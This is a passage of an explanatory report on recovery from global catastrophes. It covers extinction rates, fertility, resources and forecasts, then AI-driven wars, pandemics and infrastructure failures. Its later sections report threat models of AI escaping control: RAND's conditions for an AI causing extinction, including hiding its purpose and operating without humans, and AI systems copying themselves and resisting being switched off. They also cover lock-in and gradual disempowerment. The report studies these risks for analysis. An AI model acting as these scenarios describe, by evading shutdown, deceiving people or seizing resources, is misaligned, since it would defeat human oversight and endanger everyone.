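Most of the speed-up in recovery comes from institutions and values, which Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without that part, her best guess for recovery would be 1,100 to 18,000 years and her pessimistic range 10,000 to 165,000 years. Many of today's customs and political institutions are centuries or even millennia old, as she points out, but none has been through a catastrophe that killed 99.9 percent of the people who practised it.

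### Which dangers to count during the wait

Rodriguez next estimated the chance that humanity would die out before it recovered. She took the yearly chance of natural extinction to be 1 in 870,000, a figure from a 2019 paper by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall. If the average wait for recovery is *T* years and the yearly chance of extinction is *r*, the chance of recovering first is 1 / (1 + *rT*).

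With a wait of 33,000 years, the chance of recovery is 96.3 percent and the risk of extinction is 3.7 percent. Rodriguez reports a 97 percent chance of recovery, apparently because she rounded the smallest speed-up from 2.7 to 3, which shortens the wait to 30,000 years. With a wait of 3,700 years, the risk of extinction is 0.4 percent.

The rate of 1 in 870,000 a year is probably too high. Our genus, *Homo*, has existed for at least two million years, and at that rate it would have had only about a 10 percent chance of lasting that long. Rodriguez also gives results for a rate of 1 in 14,000, which the same paper derived from the 200,000-year history of our own species. That rate is an extreme upper limit, because it would have given our species less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving to the present.

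These rates cover only natural dangers. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguishes external threats, such as asteroids, from threats that people create, such as war. Beckstead argues that a society can keep using and spreading existing weapons even if it stops inventing new ones, so the danger during a long stall could be much greater than the natural rate. The table applies the formula to higher rates.

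| Chance of extinction per year | Average wait of 100 years | 3,700 years | 33,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 99.99% recover | 99.6% | 96% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 96% | 75% |
| 1 in 14,000 | 99% | 79% | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 21% | 3% |

The bottom-right figure is too pessimistic, because a danger of 1 in 1,000 a year is unlikely to last for 33,000 years. Nuclear warheads need skilled upkeep that a society without industry couldn't provide for long. The danger from weapons would be greatest soon after the catastrophe and again once the rebuilt society could make new ones. MacAskill has modelled that second period for a case where humanity has to face the dangers of AI twice. The natural rate is a reasonable choice for the long stretch between the two periods.

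Rodriguez's formula also leaves out permanent stagnation. It assumes that the chance of industrialising never falls to zero, so people would eventually recover unless they died out first. If there were a 10 percent chance that something had made industry impossible, the chance of recovery could not exceed 90 percent, however low the risk of extinction. Her figures of 97 to 99.99 percent therefore assume that industry would eventually return if people survived, and measure only the chance that they would survive until then.

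Climate change could be such an obstacle, and it is the main reason Rodriguez became more pessimistic after writing the draft. Extreme warming would last for hundreds of thousands of years and could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers.

### Would the survivors have enough children?

By 2026, birth rates may have fallen too low to sustain world population even without a catastrophe. According to Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think fertility is now probably below the replacement rate, the number of births per woman that keeps population steady. They put this rate at about 2.2 worldwide. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports that the United Nations still estimates 2.23 births per woman, but that the two economists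 think international statistics lag behind the recent fall.

Recovery would depend heavily on how quickly the survivors multiplied. If each woman had four children who lived to adulthood, population would double every generation, and 8 million people would become 8 billion in about ten generations, or roughly 300 years. At the average growth rate between the years 1000 and 1500, the same increase would take about 6,600 years. With 1.6 children per woman, a common figure in rich countries, the 8 million would shrink to about half a million in ten generations.

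*Population After a Catastrophe*, a report by a researcher at the charity research group CEARCH, argues that the preference for small families would survive a collapse. Shortages of contraceptives and the loss of pensions would push births up. But survivors would keep many of their ideas about education, careers and the role of women, so a woman who had planned to have one or two children wouldn't want five. If the survivors rebuilt quickly, birth rates would soon fall again, and a world reduced to 1 billion people would probably never regain 8 billion.

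That argument is most convincing for the adults who live through the catastrophe. Their grandchildren might grow up on farms where children are useful workers. The report allows for the possibility that families could become larger over time, but it doesn't show how fast that would happen.

*Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) compares three models of how people decide how many children to have. Only the Malthusian model implies that population always recovers. If families aim for whatever size is normal in their society, nothing pushes births up after a disaster.

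The third model, by the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, treats the number of children people have as a choice that depends on wages and wealth. If half the population died and all the machines and land survived, wages would rise, and so would the income that parents give up by taking time off to raise children. In Alexandrie and Eden's version of this model, the long-run fall in population can be proportionally larger than the original loss. If a catastrophe destroyed people and productive resources in the same proportion, wages wouldn't change, and the population would be permanently smaller by that proportion.

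The Malthusian model is probably a better guide to the worst catastrophes than to milder ones. A disaster that halved the population but left cities, schools and contraceptives in place might leave the population permanently smaller than it would otherwise have been. One that forced everyone back to subsistence farming could bring back large families, but population would then grow only to what simple farming could feed.

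Recent evidence from countries with low birth rates gives little reason to expect a rebound. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, found that the number of children women have over their lives has not recovered anywhere after falling low. Births rose quickly in Eastern Europe after the upheaval of the 1990s, but Brookings' *There is no optimal population size* attributes this largely to couples who had postponed having children, which can raise births in a given year without changing the number each woman eventually has. None of these countries lost its modern economy, so they provide little evidence about the most extreme case.

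If low birth rates persist, the world's population will eventually shrink even without a catastrophe. *Long-term population projections* calculates that, unless births rise towards replacement, the period with more than 2 billion people alive will last only about 400 years, and four-fifths of all human births have already happened. In *Depopulation and Longtermism*, Geruso and Spears describe such a decline, to a few hundred million people over a few centuries. Survivors of a catastrophe might therefore catch up with the population there would have been without it, simply because that population would have been shrinking.

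A smaller population doesn't have to be poorer. Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois agree that birth rates are not rebounding but argue that low fertility can be sustainable and even economically desirable, according to the research institute IIASA's summary of their commentary. Their argument concerns gradual decline in well-educated countries, whereas a sudden collapse could leave too few specialists to keep complex industries running. The world of 1950 had computers and nuclear reactors with about 2.5 billion people, so regaining much of modern technology may not require 8 billion, though it is far less certain that 100 million could do it.

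### Fuel and metal the second time

Britain industrialised with coal from near the surface, and much of that coal is now gone. Rodriguez thinks enough accessible coal remains elsewhere. The North Antelope Rochelle open-pit mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, roughly twice Britain's output in 1850. Survivors could also make charcoal from wood.

Charcoal would limit the size of an industrial economy. A hectare of managed woodland yields roughly as much energy a year as two or three tonnes of coal. Replacing Britain's coal in 1850 would have taken around 20 million hectares, nearly the whole island of Great Britain, before counting the energy lost in making charcoal. A world of 8 million people would have plenty of forest but few workers to cut and move the wood. A lack of fuel therefore seems more likely to delay rebuilding than to prevent it, at least the first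 time. Rodriguez is less sure that there would be enough resources after many collapses.

Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, argues that each civilisation uses up the resources that are easiest to reach and so makes rebuilding slower for the next. He starts from 1945, when people first had weapons that could destroy civilisation, and asks whether humanity can settle other star systems before using those weapons, which is a much harder test than regaining today's technology. The longer settlement takes, the more years of danger humanity has to survive.

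The table shows his results if a first attempt takes 155 years. The second row applies his formula to a rebuilt civilisation that has lost no resources.

| Civilisation | Chance of success if collapse has a 0.1% chance each year | If collapse has a 0.3% chance each year |
|---|---|---|
| Today's, 80 years after 1945 | 93% | 80% |
| Rebuilt, progress as fast as before | 86% | 63% |
| Rebuilt, 1.4 times slower | 80% | 52% |
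| Rebuilt, 4 times slower | 54% | 16% |
| Rebuilt, 16 times slower | 8% | Under 0.1% |

Part of the drop would occur even with the same resources, because a rebuilt civilisation would have to repeat the 80 dangerous years that we have already survived. At a yearly risk of 0.3 percent, that alone lowers the chance of success from 80 to 63 percent.

Everything else depends on how much slower progress becomes, which Arepo says he can't estimate even to the nearest factor of ten. He also assumes the yearly risk stays the same however scarce resources are. But the scarcity that slowed progress could also make large arsenals harder to build, which would lower the risk.

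If every collapse made progress four times slower, repeated attempts would add little. At a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, the second civilisation would have a 54 percent chance of success, and the third, 16 times slower than the first, would have only 8 percent. Even if people were certain to rebuild after each collapse, allowing for a third attempt would raise the total chance of success from 54 to about 58 percent.

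Rodriguez notes that survivors could melt down scrap metal from abandoned cities instead of mining ore. Arepo replies that much of this metal would corrode and scatter within about 500 years, and that recycling loses some each time. Scrap would therefore help if rebuilding took a century or two, but it would largely be gone over most of Rodriguez's range for rebuilding time, which runs from 100 to 33,000 years.

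### Knowledge and help from other regions

Societies that recovered from past catastrophes could usually trade with unharmed countries and borrow from them. Survivors of a worldwide catastrophe might not have that help. Western Europe recovered from the Black Death without outside help, but a medieval village could make most of its own tools, while a modern factory depends on parts and materials from many countries.

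When a commenter on *Population After a Catastrophe* asked whether a single region could rebuild industry, the author called it possible but uncertain. No country has all the resources that modern industry uses. The United States comes close but lacks some important metals, and the islands that would suffer least from a nuclear winter are short of energy.

The number of survivors may therefore matter less than where they are. Eight million survivors in one unharmed country would be a population about the size of Austria's, with working hospitals and universities. If they were spread evenly over all land outside Antarctica, there would be one person for every 17 square kilometres.

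Small, scattered groups also tend to lose skills. Rodriguez describes the Tasmanian effect, in which most pupils learn a craft slightly worse than their teacher knew it, and a small group may have nobody talented enough to make up the difference. People on some islands in Vanuatu stopped being able to build seagoing canoes. Europeans largely lost the Roman skill of building in concrete for well over a thousand years, even though many of the buildings were still standing.

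Books would give today's survivors an advantage. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably escape a nuclear war. After the first nuclear test in 1945, Harvard's president, James Conant, asked the university's chief librarian about microfilming the most important books and burying copies around the country. The librarian planned for 500,000 volumes, but they dropped the idea, partly because they expected libraries in university towns to survive.

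Readers would also have to understand the books. *Irrecoverable collapse*, an essay from the debate that followed the 2025 book *Essays on Longtermism*, notes that researchers have worked on storing data for very long periods but done very little to make it intelligible to a society whose language and culture have changed. Much practical skill was never written down. Books would probably be enough to preserve germ theory and crop rotation, but it is much less likely that anyone could learn to make advanced computer chips from them.

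### Survivorship bias

Humanity's survival so far may make the past look safer than it was, because only survivors can study the record. If people on each of 1,000 planets like ours faced a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction every year, about 135 of the planets would still have people after 200,000 years. All of those people would look back on an unbroken record of survival, just as they would if there had been no danger. Researchers call this effect an anthropic shadow.

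This is a problem for Rodriguez's rate of natural extinction, because that rate is based on the long survival of our own genus. The best reply uses evidence that doesn't depend on our being here. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall found their rates consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals, whose species typically last about a million years. The mammal rates don't have the same bias, because extinct mammals leave fossils that we can count. They suggest that the natural danger is small, but they don't cover dangers that people created recently.

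The bias is weaker for individual societies, because others can record their end. For example, we know that the Norse settlements in Greenland disappeared in the fifteenth century partly from what people in Iceland and Norway had written about them. Societies without writing or literate neighbours are easier to miss, so the list of failures is probably too short. Even better records wouldn't show how survivors would manage if every region collapsed at once, because all the known failures happened while people elsewhere were still thriving.

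## Would a war, pandemic or infrastructure collapse caused by AI be recoverable?

AI could contribute to familiar kinds of catastrophe. Someone might use it to design a pathogen or attack a power grid, and military software might speed up a war so much that diplomats can't stop it. People would still die of disease, violence or hunger, and the survivors would have to rebuild. The historical evidence on recovery should therefore apply, unless AI makes the losses much larger, spreads them to every region at once, makes them last much longer, or causes another catastrophe before people have recovered.

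### What AI has in common with past causes

Steinhardt sorts the causes of human catastrophes and animal extinctions into a few groups: huge natural events, such as changes in climate; fast-multiplying organisms that their victims have no defences against; and coordinated groups of people seeking land, resources or power. He reasons that a cause can do global damage only if it starts out global or has a way to spread.

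AI can spread because software can copy itself and adapt to new data. Humans evolved to cooperate in groups of about 150, while developers could train AI systems to coordinate in far larger ones. Such systems may also seek power, as armies do. If AI put many people out of work, political unrest could follow and set off other catastrophes.

Steinhardt also gives reasons for optimism, noting that no earlier technology has by itself caused a catastrophe that killed 1 percent of humanity within a decade, and that AI might help researchers prevent famines. But his count lists each event under its immediate cause, which understates technology's role in past catastrophes. The Second World War counts as a war, although aircraft and artillery did much of the killing, and a disease designed with AI would count as an epidemic.

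Steinhardt expects AI to raise the chance that an event kills a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years from 5 to 15 percent. The increase is his personal judgement and doesn't come from the historical count. If the 15 percent chance persisted, such events would happen about every 150 years instead of every 500, and the chance of another within a century of the first would rise from about 19 to 48 percent. Europe's cities took more than a century to recover from the Black Death, so more frequent catastrophes could prevent full recovery even if AI made no single catastrophe worse.

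### An engineered pandemic

Natural diseases rarely wipe out the species they infect. A pathogen that kills too many of its hosts has nowhere left to spread, unless it can also live in another species that it doesn't kill. Steinhardt worries that a pathogen designed by people could be unlike anything human defences evolved to handle. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that current AI models make it more likely that someone will use biological weapons. The survivors' recovery would depend on how many people died and where.

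The Black Death offers some guidance for death rates up to about 40 percent, although modern birth rates might not rebound as medieval ones did. For much higher death rates, the historical evidence gives implausible answers. Weil and Wilde's formula implies that if a rich country lost 90 percent of its people, the survivors would end up 23 percent richer, but a tenth of the engineers, nurses and farmers could hardly keep a modern economy running. According to *Population After a Catastrophe*, a loss of 90 percent would probably involve the misuse of AI, for instance to engineer a pandemic, so the historical evidence is weakest for the pandemics most likely to involve AI.

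The geographic reach of a pandemic may matter as much as its death rate. After the Black Death of 1348, migrants repopulated the worst-hit cities. A pandemic that struck every region about equally would leave no lightly hit places for migrants to come from. But isolated communities could shut themselves off, and some countries might keep the disease out, as a few island states did with COVID-19 for many months.

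An engineered pandemic could also recur, as plague did, though in this case because people who still had the knowledge and tools made another pathogen. Recovery would then depend on whether the survivors could stop them, as well as on births and migration.

### A war that escalates faster

A faster war isn't necessarily harder to recover from. Economic losses at the war site tend to grow with casualties, so a short war that killed few people should cause only a small loss. Speed would make recovery harder mainly if it left leaders too little time to stop a limited war from becoming nuclear. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have described six ways AI could cause a major war, but they think it probably won't.

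Casualties may also become a worse guide to economic damage. If machines do more of the fighting, a war could wreck factories and power stations while killing relatively few soldiers. Investment can repair that damage if the fighting stops. Cheap autonomous weapons might make relapses into war more common, because a defeated faction would need fewer recruits to start again. This is speculative, but renewed fighting is much more clearly linked to lasting loss than the speed of a war is.

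A nuclear war would be different in size and reach. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* summarises arguments from a 2022 tournament in which experts and practised forecasters estimated the chances of various catastrophes. Many of them thought that killing more than 10 percent of humanity would require either hundreds of weapons aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests.

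The forecasters expected a war between great powers to hit the Northern Hemisphere harder than the Southern. Undamaged countries could then trade with the survivors and lend them money, as happened after 1945, although much of the world's industry would be in the damaged half. A severe nuclear winter would remove most of that help by causing famine in countries that took no part in the war. Some forecasters thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause such a winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. AI could make nuclear war more or less likely, but the chance of recovering from one would still depend heavily on which forecasters are right about nuclear winter.

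### Failures of power grids and finance

Forecasters think smaller AI disasters are likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median was 70 percent among superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) and 35 percent among the public. Respondents most often expected the cause to be either errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or cyberattacks.

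An event that caused $100 billion in losses would be far too small to count as an economic disaster, since that is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. Reported losses from cybercrime are also small compared with national output. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expects $70 billion in 2031 if AI advances rapidly, about 0.2 percent of American output. Much of this is fraud, which moves money to criminals without destroying anything.

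A long blackout across many countries would be much worse, and it has no historical precedent. If a country lost half its output for a month and then restored power, it would lose about 4 percent of a year's output and could return to its old growth path almost at once. The danger increases with time, as water systems stop, food spoils and people die or leave. Skilled workers might then be too scattered to restart the system, as happened to Egypt's irrigation works after the Black Death. Recovery therefore depends largely on how quickly engineers can repair the first failures.

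Software shared across countries could also spread the damage much further than an earthquake or a bombing raid would. Insurance limited the lasting cost of past natural disasters, but it works best when the damage is local. If the same fault disabled systems in dozens of countries, insurers would face all the claims at once and engineers could not easily borrow equipment from neighbouring countries.

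Financial damage can last even when nothing physical breaks, as it did after past banking crises. But those crises often followed credit booms that had left banks and borrowers with debts they could not repay, whereas a cyberattack could strike a healthy banking system. If banks could restore their records from backups and people trusted the results, the loss might be brief. The damage would probably be more like that of an ordinary banking crisis if people kept withdrawing their money because they expected another attack.

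### Why it would be hard to kill everyone

Extinction would rule out recovery. In their 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers examined whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether one would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They concluded that wiping out humanity would be extremely hard, though not impossible.

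They examined three routes:

- Nuclear war. The team thinks that even an AI that launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would probably fail to kill everyone. People are too numerous and too spread out, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.
- Engineered disease. The team considers this a plausible extinction threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the main obstacle to killing the rest would be communities that had isolated themselves.
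- Changes to the climate. Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, even if only near the poles. Much more potent greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to arrange their production on an enormous scale without international monitors stopping it.

For any of these, Vermeer's team at RAND thinks an AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating without human support as society collapsed. The team argues that the attempt would fail if any of these four conditions were missing. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. Axios adds that AI would have to become much better at planning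 over long periods, hiding its actions and gaining access to real-world systems, which overlaps with RAND's conditions.

Surviving a catastrophe is much easier than recovering from it, and the RAND study deliberately excluded catastrophes that stop short of extinction. Suppose 800,000 people survived a pandemic and their numbers grew by 0.5 percent a year. They would need about 1,850 years to reach 8 billion. Even at 2 percent a year, close to the fastest the world's population has ever grown, it would take about 465 years.

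A partly successful attempt to change the climate could be especially hard to recover from. Some of the most potent greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so the damage would continue long after production stopped. The closest parallel among the cases covered so far is Ireland after the potato blight, where the land could no longer support as many people after the famine. But the Irish could emigrate to places with better prospects.

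Vermeer's article considers the three routes separately, but catastrophes can make one another worse, as famine and plague did in the fourteenth century. A war could destroy the hospitals and supply chains a country needs to contain a disease. A combination of shocks could be more dangerous than any single one, although it would still have to reach the most isolated people.

### How many catastrophes would leave survivors?

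Forecasts give a rough measure of how survivable people expect an AI catastrophe to be. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people estimated the probability that a given cause would kill more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and the probability that it would cause extinction, which the organisers defined as leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. Dividing the second probability by the first gives a rough estimate of the share of such catastrophes that would end in extinction.

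The table does this for forecasts up to 2100, using figures from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute and from the institute's report on nuclear risk.

| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
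| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

By these figures, about three-quarters or more of AI catastrophes would leave at least 5,000 survivors. But forecasters think an AI catastrophe is several times more likely to end in extinction than a nuclear one. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times more likely to cause extinction.

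The AI figures combine wars and pandemics with very different catastrophes, in which AI systems act against people on their own. The experts might think, for example, that AI-caused wars and pandemics would end in extinction 7 percent of the time, as with nuclear weapons, and that AI systems acting on their own would cause extinction half the time. The overall share would then be 25 percent if about four in ten AI catastrophes were of the second kind. The forecasters did not split their answers this way, but the example shows why 25 percent is probably too high for a war or pandemic that people started with the help of AI.

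The share also rises with time. The superforecasters' figures imply that extinction would follow 1 percent of AI catastrophes by 2030, 4 percent of those by 2050, and 18 percent of those by 2100. The forecasters seem to have expected catastrophes from less capable AI to be easier to survive.

An older survey, conducted by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in 2008, had much bleaker results. Experts put the chance of superintelligent AI killing at least a billion people by 2100 at 5 percent, and gave the same chance of it causing extinction. They apparently thought that an AI that killed that many people would kill everyone.

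### Newer forecasts

Tamay Besiroglu's *Ragnarök Question Series* on the forecasting site Metaculus includes a question on whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by 95 percent or more. The median was 68 percent when 226 people had answered. By June 2026, when 329 had answered, the figure on Metaculus was 30 percent. Metaculus gives 7 percent for a biological catastrophe, and the *Ragnarök* series gives 5 percent for a nuclear one. The series' 2024 question on natural pandemics is at 1 percent, but only 18 people had answered it.

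Losing 95 percent of the world's population would leave about 400 million people, roughly as many as were alive in 1500. This outcome is labeled near extinction in the earlier Metaculus figures in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*. Those figures, from September 2023, implied that 55 percent of AI catastrophes would be this severe, compared with 5 percent for engineered pathogens and 2 percent for nuclear war.

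In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how AI progress affects the risk of losing a tenth of humanity, but did not ask about extinction. The median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe of that size by 2100 at 2 percent if AI advances slowly and 10 percent if it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. In the rapid scenario, experts put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15 percent and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before anything on this scale happened.

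Metaculus has also asked about recovery without specifying the cause of the collapse. *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling* (2021) gives a 29 percent chance of extinction within 20 years if the population drops below 400 million by 2100. *Will human population size recover to 5 billion by 3000CE* gives a 61 percent chance that the population reaches 5 billion by 3000 if people survive those 20 years. Together, these forecasts imply about a 43 percent chance of regaining 5 billion by 3000 after such a collapse.

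Metaculus' *If the human population declines to fewer than 100 million* (2020) forecasts that returning to 1 billion would take about 1,300 years. That implies average growth of less than 0.2 percent a year, not much faster than in the late Middle Ages. MacAskill's estimate of 95 percent is much more optimistic, but it is for technology, which may not need 5 billion people.

### How much weight the forecasts can bear

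These figures are weak evidence. Only 31 people had answered the question about regaining 5 billion, and when 28 had answered, the estimate was 75 percent. Nobody alive now will learn whether the forecasts for the year 3000 were right. Commenters on the Metaculus estimates also point out that forecasters risk little by giving extinction a very low probability, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened.

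The tournament had better incentives, but experts and superforecasters still disagreed. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed anyone's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* puts the median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent among experts and 1 percent among superforecasters.

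Some of this disagreement may reflect who took part. About 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about extinction. Only 13 nuclear experts answered the questions on nuclear war.

The tournament also asked people to predict what others would say, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk from AI. Among the superforecasters in the top fifth at this task, extinction made up about 5 percent of the chance of an AI catastrophe, compared with 18 percent for all superforecasters. Among the five AI experts in the top fifth of their group, it was 8 percent, compared with 25 percent for all AI experts. This would be good evidence that AI catastrophes are more survivable than the main figures imply if people who are better at predicting others' opinions are also better at predicting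 events decades away, but nobody knows whether they are.

The age of the forecasts, however, suggests they may be too low. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The superforecasters' median date for AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. When asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070, the superforecasters gave a median 1 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, more than four times their forecast for AI-caused extinction without that assumption.

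The wording of the question can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. Experts and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed, but the tournament didn't test this. Dividing one forecast by another would cancel the error only if it changed both by the same factor, and it probably distorts tiny probabilities more than larger ones.

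*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models a standard survey question, and their median estimate of the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment was 10 percent. Their estimates varied far less than those of human experts, but the models probably learned from many of the same texts, so all 241 answers together may be little better evidence than one.

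## Is losing control to AI systems a different kind of catastrophe?

Many researchers regard losing control of AI systems as a separate kind of catastrophe because its cause would persist while people tried to recover. After a war or pandemic that people started with the help of AI, the survivors would still decide what happened next, but after a loss of control they might not.

### A cause that persists

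Most historical recoveries began after the cause had ended. A plague runs out of people to infect, armies run out of money or soldiers, and rain returns after a drought. Capable AI systems might keep going indefinitely. They could copy themselves, adapt to attempts to stop them, and use the electricity, land and factories that people would need to rebuild. They could do this without any intent to harm people, because a system pursuing almost any large goal would have a use for those resources and a reason to keep people from switching it off.

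In the long run, continuing damage matters more than the size of the initial loss. Suppose an economy is 30 percent below its old path and closes 5 percent of the gap each year. With no further damage, the gap would slowly disappear. But if something also reduced output by 1 percentage point every year, the gap would shrink only to 20 percent and stay there. At 2 points a year, it would grow to 40 percent.

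AI would not be the first persistent cause of catastrophe. Plague kept returning to Europe for more than two centuries, slave raiding in Africa lasted for up to five, and potato blight never left Ireland. Two of those three cases are among the worst for lasting loss, which supports treating persistence as the dividing line. But plague and blight could not plan. Growers eventually learned to hold back the blight by spraying their plants with copper compounds, whereas a capable AI system might notice people working on a remedy and interfere.

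### Lock-in

People can plan too, and human rulers have held on to power against their subjects' wishes, but their rule has always ended or changed. Dictators die, their successors want different things, and rebels or foreign armies overthrow governments.

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that AI able to do any mental work people can do would remove most of these limits. An institution could store an exact record of its goals and have AI systems apply them to new situations. The systems would not age, and the institution could restore them from copies if they failed or changed. If AI systems also ran its police and army, it would have no disloyal staff who could rebel. The paper concludes that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic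 and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. The paper does not claim that this is likely.

The easiest part to believe is that an institution could keep the record of its goals intact. Suppose it keeps 11 copies in different places, each copy has a 1 percent chance of going wrong in a year, and every year the institution corrects the copies to match the majority. If the failures were independent, a majority would go wrong in the same year less than once every two billion years on average. A single attack or design flaw that hit every copy would break that assumption.

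The chance that a regime ends each year determines how long people would have to wait before they could start to recover. If that chance is 2 percent, there is a 90 percent chance that the regime will be gone within 114 years. If AI lowered the yearly chance to 0.01 percent, there would be a 90 percent chance that the regime was still in power after a thousand years.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, expects AI to make this century unusually important. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he says lock-in is one of the weakest parts of his argument and calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". At the time he could link only to informal notes by Riedel. Riedel's later paper with Finnveden and Shulman supplies some of the missing analysis.

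The harder problem is making AI systems follow the record faithfully. Researchers don't know how to guarantee this, and an AI system that escaped control because its makers failed to solve the problem might also struggle with it when building a more capable successor. It could avoid the problem by only copying itself, but then a rival that kept improving might overtake it. Lock-in also needs something close to a monopoly on power, because if several states or AI systems had comparable strength, none could be sure of keeping its position. People could therefore lose control for a long time without losing it permanently.

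### Losing influence without a disaster

People might also lose control without any AI system seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and beliefs spread only if people pass them on. People also control these institutions deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but this works better when the institutions need people.

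AI could gradually weaken that dependence. A company that lets AI make most of its decisions may outcompete one that waits for human managers. If most of a government's revenue came from taxing AI companies, it would have less reason to keep its citizens satisfied. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil and tend to be less accountable to their people. As AI systems produced more of what people read and watched, culture could shift in the same way. Each change would make the others easier, because rich companies influence laws, and popular ideas influence both companies and laws.

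Every AI system in this scenario could be doing what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues think that making individual systems obedient would not be enough to prevent a gradual loss of control. In their view, nobody has a convincing plan for preventing it. They expect the loss to be effectively irreversible and think it could end in extinction if people no longer controlled enough resources to live on.

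The oil comparison has exceptions. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, partly because it already had strong institutions and partly because its government still needed people's work and taxes. If AI could do nearly all the work, only the institutions would be left to protect people's influence.

Researchers have begun to look for early signs of people losing control to AI in how they use chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, for cases that risked distorting users' beliefs or leading them to act against their own values. It found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The paper argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI acting alone. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects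 people's values less well, important decisions could drift away from what people want while humans still nominally make them. The paper studied only conversations, so it can't show whether this is happening to whole institutions.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, discusses a gradual scenario from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption slowly wear down a society until some shock makes it collapse. That collapse would show up in economic output like any other crash, whereas the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* might never produce a crash.

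### Why output could keep growing

GDP counts whatever an economy produces, no matter who decides what to produce. If AI-run companies built power stations and data centres to serve other AI-run companies, the construction would count as investment and raise GDP, even if people never benefited from it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but their share of economic influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they also lose the means to meet their needs. They warn that rapid growth could hide relative disempowerment. The table gives an invented example in which output grows 10 percent a year and people's share of it falls by either 5 or 12 percent a year.

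| Years after the start | Total output | Output going to people, share falling 5% a year | Output going to people, share falling 12% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 673 | 241 | 52 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 903 | 20 |

In the milder case, people are nine times richer after fifty years but receive less than 8 percent of what the economy produces. In the harsher case, they have lost four-fifths of what they had. Total output is the same in both cases, and an economist comparing it with the pre-AI trend would conclude that the economy had moved to a higher path.

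Consumption per person would be a better measure. In the harsher case, it would fall by more than 10 percent within four years, which meets the definition of an economic disaster. People would notice that without statistics. The milder case is harder to detect because every measure of living standards would be improving, and some people would say nothing had gone wrong.

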